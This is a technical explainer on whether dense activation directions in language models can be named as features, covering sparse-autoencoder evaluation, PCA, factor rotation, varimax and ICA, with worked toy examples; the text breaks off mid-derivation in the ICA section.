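# Can dense activation directions in language models be interpreted as named features?

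## What is a dense activation direction, and what counts as naming it?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a short word, a fragment of a longer one or a punctuation mark. Almost all current models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Each layer computes an output from this vector and adds it back to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one token after one layer is an activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of the residual stream.

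Activation vectors are long even in small models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses the open models Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose activations have 512 and 1,024 entries respectively. Almost every entry is non-zero on any given token.

Researchers don't learn much from reading an activation vector one entry at a time. Single units in neural networks are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions units in vision models that respond to both poetry and dice. Cunningham and colleagues point out that there is little reason to expect meaningful quantities in the residual stream to line up with single entries. So researchers choose other directions in the space and try to describe in words what each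 one tracks. How far this can succeed is an open question, especially for directions that matter on a large share of tokens.

### Directions and projections

In a toy residual stream with three numbers per token, the activation at one token might be (3, −1, 2). A direction is a vector of length 1, such as (0.6, 0, 0.8). The projection of the activation on this direction is the sum of the products of their matching entries, 1.8 + 0 + 1.6 = 3.4. A second token with activation (4, 2, −2.9) has a projection of 0.08, and a third with activation (−1, 5, 0.5) has a projection of −0.2. If the direction tracks some property, the first token probably has it and the other two probably don't.

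The projection can be positive or negative, and the negative end of a direction may have its own meaning. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore had annotators look at both ends where needed. Researchers can also add a multiple of the direction to an activation and see how the output changes. *Talking Heads* traces a similar process within the model itself, in which earlier layers write information into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read it out.

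### Two meanings of "dense"

The word "dense" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A matrix decomposition rebuilds a table of data from hidden variables called factors. Here the table has a row for each token and a column for each entry of the activation. The decomposition produces a table of scores, which measure how strongly each factor is present at each token, and a table of loadings, which are the weights linking each factor to each original column. A factor can be called dense either because it is active on most tokens or because its loadings spread over most of the columns.

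The number of nonzero weights in a direction doesn't determine how often it is active. A direction with nonzero weights on all 512 entries of a Pythia-70M activation might be active on one token in ten thousand, while the direction consisting of entry 17 alone might be active on every token.

The kind of density that makes a direction hard to name depends on whether the variables already have names. A psychologist who decomposes the answers to a questionnaire names a factor by reading the questions it loads on, so a factor that loads on all eighty questions is hard to name. The entries of a language model's activation vector have no names, so even a short list of loadings would not help a reader name a direction. The reader has to look at the texts on which the projection is high, and this is difficult when the direction is active on a large share of texts.

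In most of the machine-learning literature, "dense" refers to activity. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) uses the term for word vectors with few zero entries, which means that their dimensions are active on most words in the vocabulary. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation from a few active units, or latents, out of a large stock. It defines a latent as dense when it is active on more than 10% of tokens.

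In real models, the raw projection on any direction is non-zero on nearly every token, just as the second toy token had a projection of 0.08. If every non-zero projection counted as "active", every direction would be dense. "Sparse" therefore has to mean that most projections are near zero and a few are much larger, with a threshold separating the large ones from the rest.

Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3, which makes it zero for a Gaussian. A signal that is 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 elsewhere has an excess kurtosis of about 95, compared with about 5 at one token in ten and −2 at one in two. Liu and Han found that the directions in public sparse autoencoders are much less Gaussian than random directions, as expected if they are selective.

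Density therefore depends partly on the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the same direction denser without changing the model. When Sun and colleagues searched for latents that track a token's position in the text, they ignored the threshold and used the raw projection, because they hypothesized that the direction encodes position even when the value is below the threshold. They argue that position is always relevant, since a model must track how far it is into a sentence to predict the full stop. A signal of this kind has no "off" state, so any threshold for it is somewhat arbitrary.

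### Two hypotheses behind the search

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that models store features, properties such as "this text is in French", as directions, so that an activation's projection onto a direction measures how much of the property is present. The main support comes from linear probes, classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activation's entries and compare it with a cut-off. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) report that such probes are increasingly successful at extracting features, which is decent evidence that many properties correspond to directions, though not that all do. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data in which the hypothesis holds by construction. They treat it as a minimum test, because a method that fails on this data is unlikely to work on a real model. A method that passes may still fail on real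 activations if the hypothesis doesn't hold for them.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates this in small networks trained on synthetic data. One of these networks fits five features into two dimensions, as Roe and Goldstein note in *Alternative Models of Superposition*. If the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart, a feature of strength 1 has a projection of 0.31 on each neighbouring direction and −0.81 on the other two. A threshold of 0.5 removes this interference as long as only one feature is active at a time. If two features that are not neighbours are active, both at strength 1, their sum has a projection of only 0.19 on each of their directions and 0.62 on the direction between them, so the threshold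 misses both active features and detects one that is absent.

Superposition therefore helps a model only when features are rarely active together. A dense feature fits this scheme badly because it would interfere with the others all the time. Superposition is also a conjectured explanation for polysemanticity, which researchers observe in single units. If a model has more features than units, some units must represent several features.

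### What a name has to do

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, found no consensus on how to measure interpretability, and they distinguish explanations that people find useful from those that reflect the model accurately. A name for a direction should be both useful and accurate. It helps to treat the name as a hypothesis, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) do in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. The hypothesis should fit the examples on which the direction is most active and predict its activity on unselected text, including text where the activity is moderate. It should also exclude look-alikes and match the effect of changing the direction. Finally, the method should find the same direction again when rerun.

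Fitting the top examples is the easiest of these, and Lamsiyah and colleagues grade a label with no other support as weak evidence. Word intrusion tests whether the top examples belong together without relying on the researcher's own judgment. In Faruqui and colleagues' version, a judge sees five words in random order and picks the one that doesn't belong. Four are the top-ranked words on one dimension. The fifth ranks in the bottom half of that dimension but in the top tenth of another, which rules out words that rank low everywhere. One set was "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", with "identity" as the intruder. A judge who guesses is right 20% of the time. The judge only has to sense that four words belong together, not name what they share, and the test doesn't check whether words ranked below the top four fit the same pattern.

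### Predicting activity on other text

Auto-interpretation scoring also covers weaker activations, and it is practical to run on thousands of features. Cunningham and colleagues gave a language model samples of text on which a feature was active and asked it to describe the feature. The model then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other samples, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. Among the first five features of one dictionary, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, a description about words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. The best score, 0.57, went to a feature for the number 5 whose description also mentions weaker activity on personal names and some nouns. A good score therefore doesn't show that a feature has a single meaning, because a description that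 lists two unrelated things can also score well.

Later work often replaces the correlation with a yes-or-no task. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test suite for sparse autoencoders, gives the judging model a mix of sequences that activate the latent at different strengths and random control sequences. The model must pick out the ones that activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy. An accuracy of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.57 are on different scales, so one can't compare scores across papers without checking which measure each paper used.

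A yes-or-no task also doesn't test whether a description predicts how strongly a feature activates. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter test, which sorts documents into bins by how active the feature is, with a separate bin for inactive documents. A language model that has only the description must then assign each of 50 documents to its bin, and the score is the rank correlation between the assigned and true bins. For a dense direction, predicting the degree of activation is most of the test, because most of the tokens that activate it lie in the middle of its range, where top examples don't help. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a generative variant, in which a language model writes new sentences from the description alone, and these should activate the feature strongly. This catches names that are entirely wrong but is less effective at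 catching names that are too narrow, since sentences written to fit a narrow name will still activate the feature.

### Excluding look-alikes

A name can predict a feature's activations well and still describe the wrong property. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a feature whose top examples come from worked explanations, such as subtracting 5 from both sides of an equation. The feature is just as active on plain descriptions of objects or artwork that share the explanations' vocabulary, words like "cube", "category" and "accurately", so "reasoning" may be the wrong name even though it fits the top examples. Testing whether the feature responds to reasoning or to vocabulary requires text that has the vocabulary without the reasoning. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence as stronger only when the test includes such examples, called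 hard negatives.

Look-alikes can also be other features. Cunningham and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on apostrophes, and two more apostrophe features for different contexts, such as "I'll" and "don't". The name "apostrophes" fits all three. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found only 235 distinct labels among 722 features that human experts had labelled in two models. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. Some of this repetition is harmless, since more than half of the repeated labels span different layers, and a model may well represent plurals in several layers. Repeated labels within a layer are a defect. McCann proposes to test for it with pairs of texts, one that activates the feature but not a similar neighbour, and one that does the reverse. A judge given only the description must tell which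 text activates the feature, and will be right 50% of the time if the label fits both features equally well.

### Starting from the concept

Sparse probing works in the opposite direction, starting with a known concept and looking for features that match it. Researchers collect texts with and without the concept, find the few latents whose average activity differs most between the two groups, and train a linear classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy from a single latent suggests that the latent matches the concept. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) lists 35 tasks of this kind, covering professions, product categories, sentiment, human and programming languages, and news topics. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured an average accuracy of 72% with one latent and 85% with five on one public sparse autoencoder, which suggests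 that many of these concepts are not fully captured by a single latent. The method can only confirm concepts that somebody thought to list. It also shows only that the information can be read from the latents, not that the model uses it.

### Changing the direction

If a name is right, removing the direction should have the effect we would expect from the name. When Cunningham and colleagues removed their apostrophe feature, the model's score for "s" as the next token fell more than the score for any other token. This fits the name, because "s" often follows an apostrophe in English.

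Targeted probe perturbation turns this into a number. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, introduced it to find out whether a sparse autoencoder keeps similar concepts apart. They train one probe for each class, say each profession in a set of biographies. They then pick the latents that matter most to one class, set them to zero and measure all the probes again:

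score = (drop in accuracy for the chosen class) − (average drop for the other classes)

If the accuracy of the probe for nurses falls by 30 percentage points and that of the others falls by 5 on average, the score is 0.25. A high score requires removing the concept while leaving neighbouring concepts largely intact. However, the test measures only the effect on probes, not on the language model's own output. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) points out that because the score is a difference, it also rewards methods that simply edit more. Chanin found the score unreliable at its standard settings.

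Another test in *SAEBench* does check the model's output. It swaps latent values between cities to make the model place Paris in Japan, then checks that the model still gives French as the language spoken in Paris.

### Turning up again

Rerunning the method tests the direction more than its name. Sparse autoencoders start from random numbers, and McCann cites two groups who found that nominally identical training runs produce different sets of features. If a feature appears in one run but not the next, its name may describe the run as much as the model. But Lamsiyah and colleagues note that recurrence alone proves little, because a direction can return every time under the same wrong label. Principal component analysis returns the same axes on every run over the same data, and those axes have been among the hardest to name.

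## Why do factors from PCA and SVD resist naming?

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses directions by how much the data vary along them. For a language model, the data are a table of activations with one row per token, and the analysis usually begins by subtracting each column's mean. Projecting a token's row onto a direction *a* gives that token a score. The variance of these scores is *a*ᵀ*Sa*, where *S* is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each column and the covariance of each pair of columns. PCA first finds the direction with the largest variance, and each later direction has the largest variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones.

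Lengthening *a* would increase the variance without limit, so Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, require *a* to have length 1. Maximising the variance under this condition gives *Sa* = λ*a*. A vector that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of *S*, which means *S* rescales it without changing its direction. Its eigenvalue λ is the variance of its scores. The first principal component, PC1, is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

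Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the table as a product of three matrices. The middle one holds positive numbers, the singular values, in decreasing order. Truncated SVD keeps the largest *q* and sets the rest to zero. No other table built from *q* factors is closer to the original in squared error. If the columns have mean zero, the factors are the principal components that PCA finds.

Neither PCA nor SVD selects directions for being near zero on most tokens or for matching a property that people have a word for. The components also depend on the units of measurement. Lengths in millimetres have a hundred times the variance of the same lengths in centimetres, so they have more influence on PC1. Analysts often rescale every column to variance 1 for this reason, which generally produces different components.

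### Two sources and two mixed axes

A small example shows how PCA can capture all of the variance and still miss what produced it. Suppose that two independent sources, each with variance 1, write to a space with two dimensions. One measures how legal a text is and writes along *a* = (1, 0). The other measures how French it is and writes along *b* = (0.6, 0.8), at an angle of 53 degrees to *a*. The covariance matrix is *aa*ᵀ + *bb*ᵀ:

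[[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]]

Its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, with eigenvectors proportional to (2, 1) and (1, −2). PC1 therefore captures 80% of the variance. After scaling the eigenvectors to length 1, the scores are:

PC1 = 0.894 × legal + 0.894 × French

PC2 = 0.447 × legal − 0.447 × French

PC1 responds equally to both sources and PC2 contrasts them, so neither axis can be named after a single source. The texts with the highest PC1 scores would be French legal documents, and a reader who looked only at those would probably name the direction "French legal text". That name wrongly implies that English contracts and French recipes should score low. PC2 puts English contracts at one end and French recipes at the other, with French contracts and English recipes together in the middle.

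Mixing also makes directions denser. If each source were active on 10% of tokens, independently of the other, PC1 would respond on 19% of them. A component that mixed fifty such sources would respond on more than 99%.

PCA can fail to recover the sources even when they write at right angles. If the French source wrote along (0, 1), the two would be at right angles, but the data would have variance 1 in every direction, so any pair of perpendicular axes would be an equally good answer. PCA is sure to recover uncorrelated sources like these only if they write at right angles and have different variances. Superposition, if it occurs, violates the first condition.

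### Why more data doesn't settle the axes

Factor analysis tries to do more than summarise the table, since it starts from an assumption about how the data arose. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, set out the model for use on language-model activations:

*x* = *Wz* + ε

Here *x* is the activation, *z* holds a few independent Gaussian factors with variance 1, the columns of *W* are their loadings, and ε is noise that is independent across entries. The covariance of *x* is *WW*ᵀ plus the noise covariance.

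Now replace *W* by *WQ*, where *Q* is an orthogonal matrix, one that rotates or reflects the axes without changing lengths or angles. Such a matrix satisfies *QQ*ᵀ = *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix, so

(*WQ*)(*WQ*)ᵀ = *WQQ*ᵀ*W*ᵀ = *WW*ᵀ

Rotating the factors leaves the model's covariance unchanged. A Gaussian distribution is determined by its mean and covariance, so the original and rotated loadings give every possible dataset the same probability, and more data can't help choose between them. The data determine the subspace that the factors span, but the choice of axes within it is a convention.

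In the two-source example, the columns of *W* are *a* and *b*. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees turns these columns into (1.13, 0.57) and (−0.28, 0.57), which lie along PC1 and PC2. A legal source and a French source therefore produce the same covariance as a "legal plus French" source and a "French minus legal" source, so no one can tell from the covariance alone which pair produced it.

Statisticians have long argued about whether factors can be interpreted if they can be rotated without consequences. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, trace the formal result to Anderson and Rubin (1956) and quote a later statistician, Shalizi, who asked how on Earth anyone could interpret such factors. They answer that the problem is specific to Gaussian factors, and that a rotation can find the right axes when independent factors have some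 other distribution.

PCA returns definite axes, as long as no two eigenvalues are equal, because it adds the rule that each component must capture as much of the remaining variance as possible. Jolliffe and Cadima point out that rotating the first *q* components preserves the total variance they capture and only spreads it more evenly among them. The maximum-variance rule is useful for compression, but there is no general reason why it should pick out axes that can be named.

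Arbitrary axes can look meaningful, so finding a pattern along an axis is only weak evidence that the axis is special. Shafran and colleagues divided the activation spaces of two language models into regions and fitted a factor model to each. They then asked a language model whether the texts at the ends of an axis differed in meaning or in form, with "no pattern" as another option. The language model and human annotators both rarely chose "no pattern", even though other axes within the same region would have fitted the data equally well. Perhaps any axis through a small group of related texts shows some pattern.

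### Latent semantic analysis did without names

The best-known early use of SVD on text avoided the problem by leaving the factors unnamed. In *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (1990), Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues wanted to improve document search, because a search for exact words misses relevant documents that use different words for the same thing. They built a table of word counts, with a row for each word and a column for each document, and kept about 100 factors from a truncated SVD. Each word and document became a point in the resulting space. They placed a query at the weighted average of its words' positions, and the system returned the documents whose vectors were at the smallest angle to it.

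"Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis" demonstrated its method on the titles of nine technical memoranda, five about human-computer interaction and four about graph theory. An exact-word search for "human computer interaction" found three of the five titles on that subject. The other two shared no indexed word with the query, but all five were close to it in a two-factor space.

Deerwester and colleagues described the factors as "artificial concepts" and wrote, "We make no attempt to interpret the underlying factors". They also didn't rotate the factors. Rotation leaves all the angles between points unchanged, so search by angle doesn't require it. They chose the number of factors by how well the search worked, rather than by the more usual criterion of how much variance the factors captured. The success of latent semantic analysis is therefore good evidence that the space as a whole contains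 useful information about meaning, but it isn't evidence about whether single axes do.

The factors in the toy example are easy to name. The first factor of its word-count table has loadings of 0.64 on "system" and 0.40 on "user" but only 0.04 on "graph". The second has loadings of 0.62 on "graph", 0.49 on "trees" and −0.17 on "system". "Human-computer interaction" and "graph theory" would be reasonable names. The two topics share only the word "survey", so they point in nearly perpendicular directions, and they also differ in strength. The researchers had chosen the titles so that two dimensions would be enough. These conditions don't hold in a large collection, which has many topics that overlap in vocabulary.

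### Word vectors spread meaning over many dimensions

Later methods, such as word2vec and GloVe, learn a vector for each word from the words that occur near it. These vectors typically have a few hundred entries, nearly all non-zero, and their axes are even less constrained than those of PCA. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (Zobnin, 2017) explains that training usually produces one table of vectors for words and another for contexts, and that the objective depends only on the dot products between the two. Applying the same rotation to both tables leaves every dot product unchanged. These methods have no rule about variance, as PCA does, to select one set of axes, so the coordinates depend partly on the random numbers used to start training.

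In *SPINE*, which proposes a sparse alternative to these coordinates, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) picked a few words at random and found the dimensions on which each had its largest absolute values. They then listed the words with the largest absolute values on those dimensions. For "mathematics", one GloVe dimension gave "robes, tito, aviation, backward, dioceses". Two word2vec dimensions gave "leukemia, enterprises, wingspan, info, booker" and "ore, greens, badminton, hymns, clay".

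It would be difficult to name any of these dimensions. However, using absolute values may make them look somewhat worse than they are, because a list can then mix words from the positive and negative ends of a dimension, and each end might be coherent on its own. The GloVe list "kashmir, algorithms, heat, computational" could be an example. Another list, "intelligence, government, foreign, security", is already coherent, but it is unclear why that dimension is among the largest for both "mathematics" and "internet".

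Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, trained 300-dimensional GloVe vectors on English Wikipedia and collected more than 6,500 words in 110 categories, such as sciences, animals and tools. For each category and dimension, they measured how far the distribution of the category's words differed from that of the rest of the vocabulary. A high average alone doesn't link a category to a dimension, because the whole vocabulary may average just as high. Words in the jobs category, for example, averaged 0.38 on dimension 221, but the whole vocabulary averaged 0.37. Dimension 57 did distinguish the category, with an average of 0.44 for its words and −0.05 for the vocabulary.

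Some dimensions had an obvious candidate for a name, such as dimension 2, which mainly separated words about the sciences. But dimension 45 responded to three categories (housing, rooms and sciences), and dimension 6 responded weakly to a large number. A few dimensions carried most of the information about mathematics, while information about animals and tools was spread across many. A second training run from different random numbers showed nearly the same pattern of spread, ignoring the order of the dimensions.

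Şenel and colleagues then scored each dimension by how many words from its best-fitting category appeared near either end. GloVe's average score was close to that of random vectors. This is the strongest evidence here that ordinary word-vector dimensions lack names, but it applies only to names on the list of categories. The researchers had removed groups of words that shared only a grammatical property, so a dimension that tracked verbs, for example, would have received no credit for it.

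They also found that 255 of the 300 dimensions passed a test for a Gaussian distribution, and the other 45 were close to Gaussian. A sum of many independent signals tends towards a Gaussian even if each signal is sparse, so we would expect this result if every dimension mixed many properties. The data may still be non-Gaussian in other directions, at an angle to all 300 axes, where a single sparse signal stands out.

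### Can a rotation raise average interpretability?

Zobnin proved a result that seems to rule out any overall gain from rotating the axes to make them easier to name. To measure an axis's interpretability, he took every pair of words, multiplied their two values on the axis by their similarity (the dot product of their vectors), and added up the results. The total is high if similar words have similar values on the axis.

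Write *X* for the table of word vectors and *M* for (*X*ᵀ*X*)². The score of axis *k* is then the *k*-th entry on the diagonal of *M*. After a rotation *Q*, the scores are the diagonal entries of *Q*ᵀ*MQ*. The sum of a matrix's diagonal entries is its trace, and the trace doesn't change under rotation:

tr(*Q*ᵀ*MQ*) = tr(*MQQ*ᵀ) = tr(*M*)

Rotating the axes doesn't change their average score, so a rotation can make some axes more interpretable only by making others less interpretable. The principal axes concentrate the score as much as possible in the first few components.

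The proof is correct, but the conclusion depends on the measure. In the two-source example, using the covariance matrix in place of *X*ᵀ*X* changes only the scale of the scores. The original axes score 2.08 and 0.64, the principal axes score 2.56 and 0.16, and both pairs sum to 2.72. The legal and French source directions each score 2.08, so PC1, which mixes them equally, counts as more interpretable than either. This happens because the measure increases with variance, and a mixture of sources can have more variance than any one of them.

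The average also stays constant for a reason that has little to do with words. Any score of the form *q*ᵀ*Mq*, where *M* is a fixed matrix and *q* is a direction, has the same average over every set of perpendicular axes. If a score depends on the coordinates in another way, for example through their fourth powers, its average can change when the axes rotate. The average result of the word intrusion test can also change, because the test uses only a handful of words at the ends of each axis. Zobnin's theorem does not settle whether a rotation could improve the average result on such tests.

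Zobnin also didn't check the scores against human judgment, which he left for later work. Şenel and colleagues object that a measure computed from the word vectors may not reflect how people interpret them. If two unrelated words have similar vectors, an axis that groups them gets a higher score.

### When a principal component does have a name

The first principal component can still closely match a single factor if that factor is much stronger than the others, even if the others aren't at right angles to it. Suppose the legal source in the two-source example has a variance of 9 instead of 1. PC1 then captures 94% of the variance and lies about 3 degrees from the legal direction. Its scores have a correlation of 0.98 with the legal source, so "legal" would be an accurate name.

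Jolliffe and Cadima give an example from a study of 88 fossil teeth, with nine measurements of each. PC1 accounts for 78.8% of the variance, and all nine of its loadings have the same sign, so it is a weighted average of the measurements, and "overall size" describes it well. PC1 is easy to name even though its loadings are spread over every column, because all nine measurements tend to be larger in larger teeth.

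PC2 accounts for another 16.7% and contrasts the three length measurements with the six for height and width, so Jolliffe and Cadima read it as an aspect of shape. But PC1 is a general average whose loadings all have the same sign, and any direction at right angles to it must have loadings of both signs. PC2 was therefore bound to be a contrast, and only the way it groups the measurements is informative.

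A component can also get a name without capturing most of the variance. In winter records of air pressure at 1,008 points across the Northern Hemisphere, the first component captures only 21%. Meteorologists know it as the Arctic Oscillation, a difference in pressure between north and south that is strongest over the Atlantic and weaker over the Pacific. They can recognise it because the loadings form a map. When researchers added a constraint that pushes small loadings to zero, the first component shrank to the Atlantic part, known as the North Atlantic Oscillation, and still captured 17%. The two patterns differ by only four percentage points of variance, so variance alone is a poor guide to which is the real phenomenon.

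Word vectors have nameable principal components too. Zobnin applied SVD to several sets of Russian word vectors and looked at the words at both ends of each leading component. Some components separated function words such as prepositions and conjunctions from other words. Others picked out foreign words, personal names, capitalised words, or the vocabulary of Wikipedia discussion pages. Many of these are properties of form or origin rather than topic, so a test based only on semantic categories would tend to miss them.

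Zobnin also trained two models on the same Russian text and compared the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on each axis. The two models shared few of these words on their original axes. After SVD, the first components overlapped much more and appeared in almost the same order. The later components had nearly equal singular values, which left their axes almost undetermined, as in the example of two perpendicular sources with equal variance. A small change in the vectors can rotate these axes far enough to change the highest and lowest words, which a name would have to fit.

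## When does rotating the factors recover nameable ones?

Psychologists rotated factors long before anyone could prove that a rotation recovers something real. In the 1930s Louis Leon Thurstone proposed choosing the axes that leave as many zeros as possible in the table of loadings, so that each test depends on only a few factors. He called this property simple structure. Rohe and Zeng quote his surprise that such a plausible idea met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians".

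Thurstone checked his solutions by eye, drawing a scatter plot for every pair of factors (28 plots for eight factors). If the structure is simple, most points lie near the origin or along two streaks that run out from it, and the axes should follow the streaks. He warned that when the points are spread evenly inside a circle, no placement of the axes is convincing.

### What varimax rewards

In 1958 Henry Kaiser published a formula for choosing the rotation, called varimax. Let *y*ⱼ stand for the entries in column *j* of the rotated table, one for each row. Varimax picks the rotation that maximises

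*V* = Σⱼ [ mean of *y*ⱼ⁴ − (mean of *y*ⱼ²)² ]

The expression in brackets is the variance of the squared entries in one column. It is large when a column has a few big entries and many near zero, and it is zero when all the entries have the same size. Suppose four questions load on two factors as (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). The squared loadings in each column are two ones and two zeros, with variance 0.25, so the total, *V*, is 0.5. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns every loading into 0.71 or −0.71. The fit to the data is the same, but every squared loading is now 0.5, so *V* is 0. Rotation can change *V* because *V* depends on fourth powers of the loadings, which Zobnin's theorem doesn't cover.

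Kaiser summed over columns to avoid a problem with quartimax, an earlier criterion that tried to simplify each row. Slides published by Psychometrika (2016) quote his objection that quartimax often produces a general factor, on which almost every variable loads.

Varimax works on any table with a column for each factor, so it can make either the loadings or the scores sparse. Rohe and Zeng apply a separate rotation to each table. For language models, sparse scores matter more than sparse loadings.

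Rohe and Zeng tried the method on 300,000 *New York Times* articles, using a table that records which of 102,660 words each article contains. Plots of the leading principal components showed Thurstone's streaks at an angle to the axes, and varimax lined them up. The researchers first had to discard 12 of the 50 leading components because a few unusual articles dominated those 12.

Sparse factors can still be hard to name. In *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models*, Tuazon, Abubo and Olea (2026) point out that the few variables a factor loads on may be unrelated. Their method uses a table of similarities between variables, such as how close two questionnaire items are in meaning, and favours rotations that give similar variables similar loadings. This should produce more coherent factors, but the coherence is weaker evidence that the factors are real, because the researcher supplied some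 of it. The method is also hard to apply to the entries of an activation vector, which have no wording to compare.

### Why non-Gaussian factors have definite axes

Rohe and Zeng argue that Thurstone's zeros reveal the factors' axes as well as making a table easier to read. They start from James Clerk Maxwell's theorem that Gaussian variables are the only independent variables whose joint distribution stays the same after every rotation. Two independent Gaussian factors of equal variance form a round cloud with no preferred axes, whereas two independent factors that are usually zero form a cross whose arms lie along the axes.

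Their theorem on varimax has four conditions:

- The rows of the score table are independent draws from the same distribution.
- Within each row, the factors are independent of one another.
- Each factor has variance 1.
- Each factor has positive excess kurtosis.

Under these conditions, the expected value of *V* is highest when the axes match the true factors, whatever rotation the data started in. The order and signs of the factors remain unknown. The condition on variance barely restricts the model, because the rest of the model can offset a change in a factor's scale. A further theorem shows that, with noisy data, PCA followed by varimax converges on the true scores in every row as the table gains rows and columns, provided that the noise doesn't have extreme tails and the table isn't too sparse.

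A sparse enough feature always meets the condition on kurtosis. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero with probability above 5/6 has positive excess kurtosis, whatever its nonzero values are. This includes any feature that is active on fewer than one token in six.

### How mixing lowers kurtosis

The reason varimax works comes down to some short arithmetic. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, give the rule for two independent sources with variance 1. If an axis lies at an angle θ to the first source, its scores are cos θ × *s*₁ + sin θ × *s*₂, and their excess kurtosis is

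cos⁴θ × kurt(*s*₁) + sin⁴θ × kurt(*s*₂)

If each source is active on 1% of inputs, an axis along either one has an excess kurtosis of about 95. This falls to 89 when the axis is 10 degrees away, 59 at 30 degrees, and 47.5 at 45 degrees, where the axis mixes the two sources equally. The perpendicular axis has the same value at each angle, so the total for the pair falls from 190 to 95. An equal mixture of fifty such sources has an excess kurtosis of only 1.9.

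Scores that are uncorrelated and have variance 1 keep these properties under every rotation. The subtracted term in *V* is then constant, so maximising *V* is the same as maximising the total kurtosis. If the sources are Gaussian, the total kurtosis is zero at every angle, so every rotation gives the same *V*.

Varimax can fail badly on dense features. A feature that is either on or off has negative excess kurtosis if it is on between about 21% and 79% of the time. If two independent features are each on for half of all tokens, each has an excess kurtosis of −2, and an equal mixture of them has −1. Varimax selects the rotation with higher kurtosis, so it returns the 45-degree mixture, which is as far as possible from the true features.

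### Independent component analysis, step by step

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods for the same problem. In the standard example, two people talk in a room with two microphones, each of which records a different mixture of their voices, and the task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone. The model is *x* = *As*, where *x* holds the recordings, *s* holds the sources and *A* is an unknown mixing matrix. Each column of *A* is the direction along which one source contributes to *x*.

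The first step is to centre the data by subtracting the mean of each measurement.

The second step is whitening, which rescales the data so that they have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. One way is to compute the principal components and divide each one's scores by their standard deviation. If the sources are uncorrelated and have variance 1, their directions are at right angles in the whitened space, so only a rotation remains unknown. For activations with 512 entries, this reduces the free parameters from 262,144 to 130,816, which is why Hyvärinen and Oja describe whitening as half of the solution. Whitening can't determine the rotation, because whitened data remain white after any rotation, as *FastICA with Learned Scores from the Empirical Characteristic Function* (2026) explains.

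The third step is to rotate the axes so that the scores along them are as non-Gaussian as possible. A simple algorithm starts from an arbitrary direction and adjusts it until it can't make the scores any less Gaussian. It then looks for the next direction at right angles to those already found. This works because mixing usually makes scores more Gaussian, so the least Gaussian directions are the unmixed ones.

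PCA followed by varimax is very close to ICA. Rohe and Zeng apply varimax to principal component scores that all have the same variance, so the data are already white. The main difference is that ICA usually maximises the absolute value of the kurtosis, or some other measure of distance from a Gaussian. For the two features that are on half of the time, this absolute value is 2 on the true axes and 1 on the mixed ones, so ICA finds the true axes where varimax finds the worst rotation. Density alone therefore doesn't prevent ICA from recovering a feature, but Gaussian distributions can. *Tensor Methods in High Dimensional Data Analysis* (2024) gives the exact condition, which is that at most one source can be Gaussian.

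Kurtosis is sensitive to outliers. In a sample of a thousand Gaussian values, a single bad value ten standard deviations from the mean raises the excess kurtosis from about 0 to nearly 8. An algorithm that maximises kurtosis may therefore find a direction that isolates one strange data point. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend measures that grow more slowly than the fourth power, such as the average of log cosh *y*.

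### Recovering the legal and French sources

In the two-source example, the legal direction *a* = (1, 0) and the French direction *b* = (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, so no pair of perpendicular axes can match both.

Varimax without whitening has to compromise. If both sources are active on 1% of tokens, *V* is highest for the axes (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95), each about 18 degrees from one of the sources. The legal axis then has the scores

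0.95 × legal + 0.32 × French

These scores correlate at 0.95 with the legal source, so "legal" would be a fairly accurate name. But some French recipes would also get moderate scores.

Whitening removes the error. Dividing the scores of the two principal components by the square roots of their variances, 1.6 and 0.4, gives

0.707 × legal + 0.707 × French

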